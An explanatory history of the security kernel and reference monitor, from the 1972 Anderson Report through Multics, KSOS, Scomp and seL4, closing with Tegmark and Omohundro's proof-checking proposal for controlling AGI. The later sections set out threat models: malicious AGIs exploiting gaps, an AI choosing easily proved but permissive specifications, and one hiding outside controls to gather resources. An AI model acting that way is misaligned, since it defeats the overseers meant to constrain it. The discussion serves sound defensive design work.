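# The security kernel and reference monitor, and their use as models for verified components around AI

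## The Anderson Report of 1972 and its first test, Multics

A security kernel is the small part of an operating system that decides which files, programs and devices each running program may use. It implements the reference monitor, an abstract component that checks every access a program attempts against a record of what its user may do. If the kernel works, the protected data stays safe even if the rest of the system contains mistakes or hostile code. Advisers to the US Air Force proposed this design in 1972, and engineers spent the following decades trying to build such kernels and prove them correct. Researchers now propose the same arrangement for artificial intelligence. Some want hardware and software that check a mathematical proof before letting a program run. Others place monitors around AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running commands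 or sending messages.

### The malicious user

The Air Force's problem came from time-sharing. Earlier computers served one user at a time, so operators could run Secret and unclassified jobs separately. From the mid-1960s manufacturers sold machines that held several users' programs in memory at once, with only the operating system to keep them apart. The Air Force wanted these machines to have multilevel security, so that one computer could handle data at several classification levels for people with different clearances. No system on the market could do this, so Air Force commands bought separate computers for separate applications, ran classified work at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the highest level of data on the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, estimated that such workarounds cost about $100 million a year.

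James P. Anderson, a consultant, wrote up the findings of an expert panel in two volumes that computer scientists usually call the Anderson Report. The panel was mainly concerned with the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes and runs programs to attack the operating system from inside. It was less worried about outsiders, because physical barriers, clearances and encrypted lines dealt with them reasonably well.

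The hardware of the time confined a program to its own region of memory in the user state, but suspended that check in the supervisor state, because the operating system had to reach all of memory to do its work. Nearly the whole operating system ran in the supervisor state, and a typical one had 100,000 instructions or more. A mistake in any of them could give an attacker access to the entire machine. For example, an ordinary program might ask a system service to copy data to an address the program had no right to access, and on most machines the service could not identify the caller.

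Repairing the mistakes one at a time achieved little. Anderson describes a large system that was successfully attacked. Engineers then spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to it, but a second attack succeeded with less than one person-week of effort. If the second attack had failed, it would have shown only that one particular team had found nothing.

### The reference monitor and its three requirements

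The panel proposed putting everything that security depends on in one small part of the system. The design starts with a table that has a row for each subject (a user, or a program working for one) and a column for each object (a file, a program, a device). Each cell lists the kinds of access the subject has to the object, such as read or write. The reference monitor checks every attempted access against the table. Anderson calls the actual hardware and software that do this the reference validation mechanism. The security kernel contains that mechanism along with the other security functions, such as the programs that keep the table up to date.

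The reference validation mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. A program that can alter the mechanism can get past it, and then the checks are worth nothing.
2. It must run at every access, a requirement now called complete mediation. If some group of programs escapes the check, nothing restrains them, so they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
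3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it gives the right answer in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Honeywell's operating system GCOS III is an example of a conventional design that does not meet these requirements. The hardware checked a user program's memory references against a register that marked the bounds of the program's region. But the check stopped whenever the supervisor took over to handle input and output for the program, which breaks the second requirement. If the supervisor itself is treated as the reference validation mechanism, the mechanism has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the third. Anderson thought the number of successful attacks on GCOS III was enough to show that it was not tamperproof.

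The third requirement is the most important. Any designer can claim that a mechanism is tamper-proof and always runs, and the designers of GCOS had aimed to make theirs tamper-proof. Only analysis can show whether the claim is true, and people can analyse only a limited amount of code.

The panel's statement of security principles, in the second volume, uses the words "it is hypothesized" to introduce the claim that a reference monitor can secure a system against a malicious programmer. Anderson credits the underlying ideas to Butler Lampson and to Scott Graham and Peter Denning, who had developed abstract models of protection in the preceding few years. The panel limited the claim by assuming that the hardware works properly and by leaving physical security, user identification and the protection of communication lines to other means. Even if a reference monitor enforces a user's permissions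 correctly, a thief who has the user's password can still get the user's files.

### What there is to prove

To meet the third requirement fully, the kernel's builders would have to prove the kernel correct, which takes a formal specification and formal verification. A formal specification is a statement in mathematical language of what a system must do. For a kernel, part of it might be that, for every program *p* and file *f*, the kernel lets *p* read *f* only if the table has "read" in the cell for *p* and *f*. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually machine-checked, that a design or a program meets its formal specification. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input. But it proves only what is in the specification, so if the specification leaves out a way for data to escape, a program proved correct may still leak data that way.

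Anderson wanted the builders first to prove that an abstract model of the system is secure, then to show that the design agrees with the model, and finally that the code agrees with the design.

The model needs a security policy, the rules that separate allowed accesses from forbidden ones. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research contractor MITRE, supplied the policy that became standard in military work, and Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, later restated it in modern notation. In simplified form, give each classification a number: Unclassified is 0, Confidential 1, Secret 2 and Top Secret 3. Write *L(s)* for the level at which a subject *s* is working and *L(o)* for the level of an object *o*. The two rules are:

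- *s* may read *o* only if *L(s)* ≥ *L(o)*. This is the "simple security" rule, or "no read up".
- *s* may write to *o* only if *L(s)* ≤ *L(o)*. This is the "star property", or "no write down".

Real labels also carry categories, such as the name of a restricted project. One label is at least as high as another only if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. For some pairs, neither label is at least as high as the other, so a user with one may not read data with the other. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) is a tutorial on lattices, the mathematical structure that such labels form.

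If a process runs at Secret (level 2) and a file is marked Unclassified (level 0), the kernel lets the process read the file, because reading requires the process's level to be at least as high as the file's, and 2 ≥ 0. The kernel doesn't let the process write to the file, because writing requires the process's level to be no higher than the file's, and 2 ≤ 0 is false.

The second rule stops a program working at Secret from writing to an Unclassified file. People with a Secret clearance can presumably be trusted not to copy secrets into an open file, but the rule is still needed because programs do the writing, and their users may know very little about them. Suppose an uncleared programmer writes a text editor and hides extra instructions in it. This is a Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden harmful function. When an officer uses the editor on a Secret report, the hidden instructions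 copy the text into an Unclassified file, which the programmer later opens. The first rule alone would allow this, because the officer's program read a Secret file while working at Secret, and the programmer read an Unclassified file. The second rule blocks the copy, and its great advantage is that nobody has to discover the Trojan horse first. However, it also blocks harmless writing, such as an ordinary unclassified memo that the officer wants to send while logged in at Secret.

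Bell and LaPadula also proved a "Basic Security Theorem" about their model, which treats the computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next. They showed that if the first state satisfies the rules, and no step leads from a state that satisfies them to one that breaks them, then the machine never reaches a state that breaks them. McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, objected that one can prove the same theorem for models that are obviously not secure. He has a point, because the reasoning works for almost any rule. The theorem doesn't help us judge whether the rules capture what people mean by security.

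### Breaking into Multics

The panel favoured Multics as the base for a prototype. Its designers had conceived the time-sharing system in 1965 as a "computer utility", one large machine for many users whose interests might conflict, and security had been a goal from the beginning. The hardware also suited the plan because it could quickly do most of what a reference monitor has to do. A Multics program reached memory through descriptors, entries that stated which region the program could use and in what way, and the processor checked each reference against them.

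Anderson budgeted $7.0 million for the prototype over fiscal years 1973 to 1978: $0.25 million in the first year, then $2.0 million, $2.15 million, $1.5 million, $0.7 million and $0.4 million. Of the total, $4.0 million was for computer support and $0.3 million was for certifying the finished kernel, the step on which the whole scheme depended.

The Air Force wanted to use Multics at its Data Services Center in the Pentagon and asked Honeywell, the manufacturer, to strengthen the system's security. Honeywell at first declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show that it was not. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 evaluation with a commentary on what had happened since.

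Working from ordinary accounts, Karger and Schell found exploitable weaknesses in both the hardware and the software. One was in an obsolete supervisor function that still mishandled the data callers passed to it. The history site Multicians recounts that the team handed Tom Van Vleck, one of the developers, his own password on a slip of paper. Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was much better designed than its contemporaries and could serve a Pentagon site where every user had at least a Secret clearance. They thought it was unfit for a system open to uncleared users but could become the base for one.

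In their later commentary they called the individual flaws considerably less important than something else they had done, which was to plant a trap door: a hidden change that lets its author past the protection. They put it into the Multics development system at MIT. Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon as part of the regular software. The trap door was harmless as it stood, though changing a single instruction would have armed it. The 1974 evaluation even contained a hint that it existed, and still nobody found it for about a year after publication, until an intensive audit at a General Motors site turned up an odd error message. (Multicians has it that nobody ever discovered a back door in this generation of Multics. Karger and Schell, who planted one, are the better witnesses.)

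An attacker who subverts the protection mechanism can choose the hole instead of relying on an accidental flaw, which the attacker must find and a repair removes. The attacker can also make the hole open only to a secret key that no tester will happen to type. Karger and Schell therefore call quality testing and friendly hacking useless against this threat. The supplier then ships the hole to every customer. Inspecting the source code may not reveal it either. Karger and Schell pointed out in their 1974 evaluation that a doctored compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could insert a trap door into the operating system whenever it compiled one. It could also insert the same behaviour into new versions of itself. Ken Thompson later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He credited the idea to an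 Air Force document he could not identify, which was the 1974 evaluation.

Trap doors complicate the first of the three requirements, because a kernel that resists every attack from the programs it controls may still have been altered before it reached the customer. The panel had partly foreseen this problem. Anderson wanted cleared staff to write the kernel in a secure environment, using compilers that either were certified free of trap doors or produced output that could be checked independently.

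### The kernel project

The evaluation persuaded Honeywell to add the Access Isolation Mechanism to Multics, under Air Force supervision. The mechanism attached a level and categories to all information in the system and enforced the two Bell-LaPadula rules. Van Vleck recounts in *B2 Security Evaluation* that the Pentagon centre eventually ran six Multics machines, that two of them stored data of more than one level, and that everyone who used a machine holding classified data had a clearance. Honeywell also shipped the mechanism to every other Multics customer.

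The new controls did not address covert timing channels. A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it. For example, a Secret program could alternately slow down and speed up the machine in a pattern that an Unclassified program can time, without writing to a forbidden file. Someone who later worked on the system's official evaluation built a tool that sent data from Top Secret to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, about the speed of a teletype.

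The system had not become any smaller either. In 1974 the part of Multics that could compromise security had some 54,000 lines of source code, and perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on it. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) describes the attempt, begun in 1974, to do what the panel had recommended. MIT would look for ways to simplify the supervisor while MITRE, and later the research institute SRI, wrote formal specifications for it. Analysts would then prove that the specifications matched the Bell-LaPadula model, programmers would rebuild the supervisor, and finally the new code would be certified against the specifications. The researchers judged that program verification was not yet practical for anything so large, so they planned to prove only some components and to rely for the rest on expert readers, experience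 in use and a team of attackers.

The MIT work showed that the supervisor was hard to audit both because of its length and because its parts depended on each other. One part moved pages of data between disk and memory. While it waited for the disk, it called on a second part to give the processor to another program. That second part kept the records of idle programs in the same virtual memory that the first part managed. Because each relied on the other, an auditor could not show that either was correct without first assuming that both were. The researchers removed this circular dependency by splitting the second part in two. A lower layer handled a fixed number of virtual processors whose records always stayed in main memory, and an upper layer shared these processors among any number of user programs. Other circular dependencies involved disk quotas and full disks, and Schroeder and colleagues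 found that those involving such exceptional conditions were the hardest to remove.

They estimated that their proposals together could cut the kernel from 101,623 lines, on a fuller count, to about 38,000. Some of the reduction came from having the kernel guarantee less, which made a proof easier because there was less to prove. The final round of cuts moved the access control lists, which let users decide who may see their files, out of the kernel. The kernel would still keep Secret data from an Unclassified user, but a bug in uncertified code could expose one user's files to another with the same clearance.

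Budget cuts ended the project. Shafer (1978), in *Multilevel Computer Security Requirements of the World Wide Military Command and Control*, a letter from the General Accounting Office to the Secretary of Defense, traced the decision to budget instructions of 4 August 1976 that required the Air Force to defer $1.3 million of research spending. On 23 August the Air Force Systems Command ordered the whole multilevel security programme to end during fiscal year 1977. The programme had by then cost over $9.1 million, and the Air Force broke up most of the team. Shafer thought the programme had shown promise and blamed the lack of any central authority over such work, noting that the Army and Navy had been waiting for its results. Work on the Multics kernel stopped in October 1976, after the simplification experiments were done and most of the specifications were written, but before anyone had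 started to verify them.

Multics never tested the panel's hypothesis, because nobody finished the kernel. It isn't clear how fast the finished system would have been. Schroeder and colleagues believed they had shown that the kernel could be greatly reduced without harming performance, but Van Vleck remembers a noticeable slowdown that Honeywell lacked the resources to fix. None of the simplified designs reached the product.

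### The B2 rating

On 1 September 1985, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, gave Multics a class B2 security rating under its "Orange Book" criteria. Class B2 required a formally documented security policy but not formal verification.

The link between Multics and its policy was much looser than a proof. During the evaluation, David Bell read the documents and reported that nothing connected the design to the model he and LaPadula had written. He volunteered to write a cross-reference matching each function of the system to one or more rules of the model. The designers sent it back with corrections. Some functions on his list were not visible at the boundary of the trusted computing base (everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold), and others that were visible had been missing from the documents. Bell and the designers kept revising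 the cross-reference until both sides were satisfied.

The evaluators also attacked the system, from February to July 1984. Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist on the team, was confident that they would find nothing serious, but he wrote a successful attack on the first evening. The team confirmed 70 flaws. Three-quarters were not exploitable, but five gave an attacker control of the entire machine. None was a design error. In one, a supervisor function checked that a number was not too low but did not check that it was not too high. Honeywell repaired the flaws quickly, and Sibert did not regard them as a serious mark against Multics. They still bear on the panel's argument, because they show that a decade after the first evaluation, slips of one or two lines could defeat all the protection in a system with a sound architecture and careful programmers. The privileged code was still too large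 for anyone to check completely, so such slips could remain in it. A proof that the code met its specification would have been one way to catch them.

Van Vleck notes that the next class up would have required the restructuring that the kernel project had planned. The existing rating depended partly on Honeywell's promises of further testing and documentation. Honeywell never did that work because it cancelled Multics in June 1986, the month the evaluation report came out. Karger and Schell confirm that Multics was never rebuilt around a security kernel or formally verified.

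## KSOS, Scomp and the verified kernels that followed

When work on the Multics kernel stopped in 1976, the Defense Department was already preparing a second attempt on a much smaller machine. The Kernelized Secure Operating System, or KSOS, was to be a secure replacement for UNIX on the PDP-11/70 minicomputer. Ford Aerospace built it, and the research institute SRI did much of the mathematics. The contract called for a provably secure kernel that would support existing UNIX programs and run at least half as fast as UNIX. The project's final report, Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS)* (1981), gives a frank account of how much of this the company achieved.

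KSOS had three parts. The kernel was a primitive operating system that managed files, devices, memory and running programs and enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules. Other software made requests to it through 34 kernel calls. The second part, an emulator attached to every UNIX program, translated UNIX requests into kernel calls. Ford gave the emulator no power to break the kernel's rules because it was to get less scrutiny than the kernel.

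The third part was a collection of programs for logging in, printing, mail, backups and administration. Some of these were trusted processes, which had permission to break one or more of the kernel's rules to do necessary work. One of them let a user lower the classification of a file. It held the file open for exclusive use while it displayed the contents and changed the level, so that no other program could swap the contents after the user had looked. KSOS gave narrow powers to individual programs, whereas ordinary UNIX gives an administrator, the "superuser", power over everything. The third part grew to more than half of the software written for the system.

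### Eighteen hundred theorems

Ford and SRI wrote a formal specification of the kernel's calls, stating what each call changed and which errors it could return. A program then generated a formula for each place in the specification where information moved. If all the formulas were true, the specification obeyed the security policy. An automatic theorem prover tried to prove each of the roughly 1,800 formulas. The job was too heavy to run during the day, so the engineers ran it about once a day, submitting it at night and correcting the specification in the morning.

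One call, for example, created a new memory segment *s* and, according to the specification, copied some information from the calling process *p* into the segment's record. Information may flow only to the same level or a higher one, so the program produced the formula *L(p)* ≤ *L(s)*. The prover could not prove this because the specification did not relate the two levels. The remedy was to add the formula to the specification as a condition.

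The runs exposed subtle flaws that Ford, SRI and the government's reviewers had missed in repeated readings. One flaw let a program learn from an error value whether a process at a higher level existed, so hidden code at the higher level could have sent it signals by starting and ending processes.

On 19 November 1979 the prover left 521 formulas unproved. By 12 February 1980 it left 138 out of 1,596. Ford's text gives 315 for a run a week earlier. An unproved formula could indicate a flaw, but it could also be true and too hard for the prover, or concern something outside the security model. People had to work out which was the case.

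They could also give the prover facts to assume without proof, which was risky. For several runs, they included the false assumption that programs access only objects at their own level. Under that assumption information can never move down a level, so the prover accepted formulas it should have rejected. Ford admits that a false assumption once led to a proof that an insecure system was secure.

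Ford describes the proof process as entirely automated after the initial setup, but Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*, recalls "extensive human assistance". Both descriptions can be right, because the overnight run was unattended but people spent the days rewriting the specification, supplying facts and studying the failures.

### From the specification to the code

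These proofs covered the kernel's specification, not its code. If a programmer had reversed a comparison in the code, all 1,800 formulas could still have been true. Ford had planned tools to prove that the code matched the specification, but the only code proof it completed was for a procedure that compared two security levels. Engineers had first simplified the procedure so much that Ford calls it "very much a toy example".

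Comparing one module with its specification by hand took two person-days and showed why going further was difficult. The first function matched its specification well. The second function's specification had a parameter for data that was in transit from a device in the real machine, and nothing in the code corresponded to that parameter. To prove that this function matched, Ford would also have had to describe part of the computer's hardware mathematically.

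Testing might have narrowed the gap, but time and money ran out before an independent team could run its formal tests. The team had tried to derive test cases from the formal specification, then gave up and began writing them from the ordinary design documents. Programmers had tested most of the finished code informally. The proofs applied to an earlier version of the specification, and no one verified the final one. By the end, each module had several descriptions that generally disagreed with one another.

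The trusted processes were a more basic problem. Under Bell and LaPadula's theorem, one step that breaks the rules removes the guarantee for every later state, but a working system needs such steps for maintenance. Ford limited some of the damage, for example by adding delays that restricted how often users could make a trusted service break the rules. But it had no general definition of correctness for a trusted process and verified none of the specifications for the software outside the kernel.

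KSOS also fell far short of its speed target. Ford put the whole system at about ten times slower than UNIX. John Nagle, who wrote its file system, put it at about a quarter of the speed of a comparable UNIX in *Unix (In)Security*, where he posted as jbn (1985). He blamed the emulator and the PDP-11's small address space, which had forced the team to remove the kernel's speed optimisations to make it fit. He also thought the proof work "not too useful in practice". Ford estimated that the kernel alone took only about 1.5 times as long as UNIX to do equivalent work. Nagle reported in 1985 that the contractor Logicon was still using the kernel, without the emulator.

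Logicon took over development of KSOS in 1981. Perrine recounts that KSOS became the base for Navy and Air Force systems such as ACCAT GUARD and USAFE GUARD. A guard sits between networks at different classification levels and controls what may pass between them. This job was narrower than general time-sharing, and it suited a small kernel with a few special programs on top. Logicon's successor project was a version for the larger VAX computer. The Defense Department cancelled it in September 1988, along with many other security projects, shortly after the first user had logged in.

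### Scomp and class A1

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, or Scomp, was originally meant to connect terminals to the kernel-based Multics. When the Multics project collapsed, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, helped the Scomp project continue, and Honeywell turned the machine into a general-purpose system similar to UNIX. Its software followed the KSOS design closely enough that Ford called it KSOS-6.

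The main difference was that Ford had to use an unmodified PDP-11, while Honeywell added a security module to its Level 6 minicomputer. The kernel decided whether a program could use a region of memory or a device, and recorded the decision in a descriptor. The module checked later references against the descriptor at hardware speed. It also checked transfers between devices and memory, which had bypassed the checks in GCOS III.

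Padilla and Benzel (1985) report in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* that the government's evaluators rated the system A1, the highest class in the Orange Book. Multics later received a B2 rating under the same criteria. In ascending order, the classes were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. The C classes required permissions that users could set themselves, the B classes added classification labels and increasingly strict structure, and A1 added formal proof.

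Class A1 required a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the trusted computing base as seen from outside, and verification that the specification satisfied the model. The code needed only an informal argument that it matched the specification. A design proof might not catch errors like the missing range check that let evaluators take over Multics. Padilla and Benzel state that Honeywell had corrected every flaw found in testing, but that there was no guarantee that none remained.

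The Orange Book's drafters knew about the gap. Schaefer, who helped write the book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the drafts contained a class above A1, called A2, for verified code. The drafters dropped A2 in January 1983 because nobody could yet meet it, and they expected to have to redefine it if code proofs ever became practical.

Military customers used Scomp mainly for jobs such as guarding mail between networks, and it was never a mass-market product. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* finds that by 1990 only Scomp and Multics had completed evaluation as general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above, but it gives no sales figure for Scomp. Between 1984 and 1998, only four evaluations of any kind of product ended in an A1 rating. BAE Systems was still selling an updated Scomp in 2014.

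### Why so few followed

Some of the difficulty was technical. Nobody found a way to remove covert channels completely from a shared machine. Some part of the system has to divide processor time, memory and disk space among programs at every security level, and to do this well it needs information about what they are doing. Hostile programs can signal to each other through this allocator even if, as Schaefer points out, it meets its specification exactly. Builders could slow the channels down or record their use, but this often reduced performance.

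Evaluation was also slow. The Orange Book turned out to contain wording that its own writers understood differently, so evaluators began issuing formal interpretations, which took weeks to years. These tended to add requirements, and they applied even to products already under evaluation. By the time a rating arrived, the evaluated version was often several releases behind the one on sale. Schaefer recalls vendors abandoning products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

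Few customers bought even the products that passed evaluation. When Multics became the first B2 system, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2 because only one product could meet that requirement. Schaefer could not persuade most of the evaluation centre's own managers to use the systems it had approved. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) likewise conclude in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that the market undercut the effort to build high-security systems.

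Digital Equipment's VAX security kernel was aimed at class A1. It was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several, so customers could keep running Digital's ordinary operating systems on it. Paul Karger, one of the two officers who had broken into Multics, was among its designers. The team countered timing channels by making the clocks visible to programs deliberately imprecise. The kernel was fast enough for the engineers to do much of their own development work on it. Digital still cancelled it in 1990, before it went on sale, because the company expected too few customers.

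People who had worked together on Air Force security in the 1970s drew different lessons from this record. Lipner, who led the VAX project at Digital, thinks the government asked for the wrong things. Commercial customers didn't want classification labels, and even military users struggled with them. In an experiment with military messages, a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model proved almost unusable. Such systems needed trusted processes to do their work, but the model no longer guaranteed much once these were added. Lipner calls mandatory labels and formal models of them "blind alleys" that took up years of research.

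In their 2002 commentary on the Multics evaluation, Karger and Roger Schell argued that the method was sound and that the industry had ignored it. In their view, the A1 systems had shown that a verifiable kernel could be built and could resist professional attackers, while the major vendors kept selling products weaker than Multics. Schaefer largely agrees, and Perrine complains that engineers kept reinventing the old systems' features because nobody had taught them the history.

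The two explanations are partly about different things. Digital's experience supports Lipner's point about demand, because a good kernel found too few buyers, but it doesn't show that the kernel was insecure. Lipner also notes that evaluated products later fared no better under attack than others, but most of those were ordinary commercial systems rated far below A1, so their failures are weak evidence about kernels. But Karger and Schell have little evidence of how A1 systems hold up under attack, because so few people used them.

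### seL4

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, which reported the kind of code-level proof that KSOS lacked. seL4 is a microkernel, which handles only basic functions such as memory protection, scheduling and messages between programs. File systems and most device drivers run outside it. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Perrine recalls that the KSOS generation considered the UNIX kernel of its day, at 10,000 lines, much too big to verify.

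The team proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows. This rules out entire classes of programming mistakes, including the missing checks that had made Multics insecure. The kernel took about two person-years to write. The proof took about 20, roughly nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. A computer checked the proof, which ran to about 200,000 lines.

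The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. For some processors, researchers later removed the compiler assumption by proving that the machine code matches the C. They also proved that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from altering or reading another's data without permission, although this proof does not cover timing channels. Proofs about software cannot rule out hardware flaws such as Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, which let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read memory reserved for the kernel.

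seL4 does not build in the military's classification rules. It controls access with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each give a program particular rights to a particular object, and the designer of the whole system decides which program gets which token. This avoids the requirement that Lipner thinks customers never wanted, and keeps the small, provable kernel that Karger and Schell defended. The problem of trusted processes remains, though. A mail guard built on seL4 would still need a program to decide which messages may leave, and the kernel's proof doesn't cover that program's decisions.

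In the 2010s a US military research programme put seL4 into an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional attackers, given control of one part of the helicopter's software, could not break out into the rest. As of 2025 the non-profit seL4 Foundation maintained the kernel as open-source software, with proofs for versions that run on ARM, RISC-V and Intel-compatible processors. Those proofs covered the kernel only when it ran on a single processor core. The version for multicore processors, which most phones and servers use, was still unverified.

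## Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for provably safe systems

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, expect AI to make proofs like seL4's quick and cheap to produce, and want to use them to control AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they propose that powerful computers and dangerous machines act only after checking a mathematical proof that the action obeys rules people have written.

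Tegmark and Omohundro focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. They expect every AGI to hack computers as well as the best human hackers, and they expect some AGIs to be malicious or to work for malicious people. AI companies train their models to behave well, but users can often get around the training, and anyone can alter a model whose files are public. They therefore want to make harmful actions themselves impossible.

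### Proofs, hardware and contracts

The basic component is proof-carrying code, software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a given specification. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis, and early applications were limited to proofs of modest properties, such as that a program never treats one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI will find proofs of much more ambitious properties, including ones too complex for people to prove.

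Provably compliant hardware is a physical device that provably meets a formal specification. One example is a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, that can run only code with a valid proof. A provable contract is secure hardware that controls a physical action, such as a drone's take-off, and allows the action only after checking that it complies with a specification. A provable meta-contract controls how people create and change other contracts, for example by requiring a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode basic human values.

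Most of the powerful AI deployed under this scheme would not be neural networks, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider networks too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark (2023) described a small demonstration in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated procedure to turn it into a Python program, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. But people already knew a simple algorithm for addition, so the demonstration is weak evidence that anyone could do the same with a language model.

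### A DNA synthesiser that checks proofs

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA with whatever sequence its user enters. In one of the scenarios Tegmark and Omohundro discuss, terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus and then have a laboratory make it. They want the synthesiser not to operate without a proof of safety. They don't go through the procedure, but their definitions imply something like this:

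1. People write a formal condition *C*. The machine may make a sequence *x* only if *C(x)* is true.
2. A user, or an AI working for the user, submits *x* together with a proof of *C(x)*.
3. A checker inside the machine's secure hardware goes through the proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by an allowed rule, and the last line must be *C(x)* for the sequence submitted.
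4. If every line passes, the hardware starts the synthesis. Otherwise nothing happens.
5. If sensors detect that someone is opening or altering the machine, it erases the cryptographic keys it needs to work. Engineers call this "zeroisation".

How much safety this provides depends on *C*. Suppose a regulator reviews sequences and signs each approved one with a secret key. Let *k* be the matching public key and *σ* the signature that arrives with *x*. Then *C(x)* can be the condition *Verify(k, x, σ) = true*, where *Verify* is a standard calculation like the one a web browser uses to check a site's certificate. The machine can do this calculation itself, so the user doesn't have to prove anything. The manufacturer only has to prove once, for the whole product line, that the controller never starts the synthesis unless *Verify* returns true.

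A valid signature shows only that someone with the regulator's key approved the sequence. If the regulator approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it even though every proof about the machine is correct.

Suppose instead that *C(x)* means "*x* is harmless to humans". Nobody knows how to write this as a formula. It would have to cover a virus grown from the sequence, a gene inserted into a bacterium and every other use, in people of every age and state of health. A biologist who was confident that a sequence was harmless still couldn't prove it, because biology has no axioms from which harmlessness follows. Tegmark and Omohundro move between the two kinds of condition. In their bioterrorism example, designs have to be "provably safe for humans", but their list of what a contract can check begins with cryptographic signatures.

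### What the AI may write

The AI that writes the code and the proof doesn't need to be trusted at all, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it and, if the axioms are sound, a false statement has no valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro don't allow an AI to write the proof checker, since it could make the checker accept anything. They also want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, because an AI in charge could choose a condition that is easy to prove but still permits the harm.

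The checker can be small because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It only compares each line of the proof with a fixed list of rules, so it needs no insight into the program. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a verifier for the formal language MetaMath that has 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. The number of possible proofs, however, grows exponentially with length. A proof 40 bits long has 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Splitting the problem into two independent proofs of 20 bits each would leave 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, or about 2.1 million. Language models can suggest ways to split a problem, which is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to succeed at finding proofs.

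The checker's 300 lines are about a thirtieth of the size of seL4, but the trusted computing base also includes the processor, the operating system and the software that runs Python. Someone also has to describe the programming language and the machine mathematically, so that the theorem is about the program that will actually run. If that description is wrong, the checker may accept a valid proof that doesn't apply to the real machine.

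### Comparison with the reference monitor

Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as an example of what people can verify "with gargantuan effort". They don't mention the reference monitor, the security kernel or the Anderson Report, so any comparison with them is an interpretation. But the resemblance is strong, because in both designs a small trusted component stands between untrusted software and whatever the software could damage.

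The proposal comes closest to meeting the requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse. To make it tamper-proof, Tegmark and Omohundro rely on sensors and zeroisation, and they mention Apple's Secure Enclave as an existing product with some of the necessary features. They also consider sabotage before delivery, which Karger and Schell had demonstrated in software with their Multics trap door. They cite a hardware example, a chip with a hidden capacitor that charges when a program uses a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door. As remedies, they propose provably protected manufacturing, which they don't explain how to achieve, and chips designed for easier inspection, which they list as a research problem.

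Complete mediation is much harder here than it was for an operating system. A kernel has to check the programs on one computer, while Tegmark and Omohundro need a checker in every powerful computer and every dangerous machine, because an attacker will look for a machine without one. They would make the checks compulsory through global standards. Omohundro has pointed out that anyone can buy a DNA synthesiser with no such controls for a few thousand dollars. He also concedes that an AI that hid outside the system and gathered its own resources could be a huge problem.

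A reference monitor decides by looking up a permission in a table filled in beforehand, while Tegmark and Omohundro's checker requires a proof from the party it is meant to control. The checker can therefore approve a program that nobody has seen before, without anyone having to judge its author. But it will also block a safe program if the author can't find a proof.

### The "only path" argument

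The paper's subtitle is "The only path to controllable AGI". Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states.
2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
3. So if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
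4. A sufficiently capable AGI may find that way, and will exploit it if it is malicious or a malicious person controls it.
5. So people need technology for which a safety proof exists. They also need to see and check the proof, since an adversary can fake other kinds of evidence.

The third step holds for a finite, exactly specified system, and it doesn't need Gödel's theorem. If the system can never reach an unsafe state, one can prove this by listing every state it can reach and checking that all of them are safe and that no step leads off the list. This is the same reasoning as in Bell and LaPadula's theorem. So if no such proof exists, some sequence of steps leads to an unsafe state.

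However, the proof may be far too long to write down. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with almost 2,500 digits. Shorter proofs often exist, as seL4 shows, but they are not guaranteed to. If engineers fail to find a proof, the system may still be safe.

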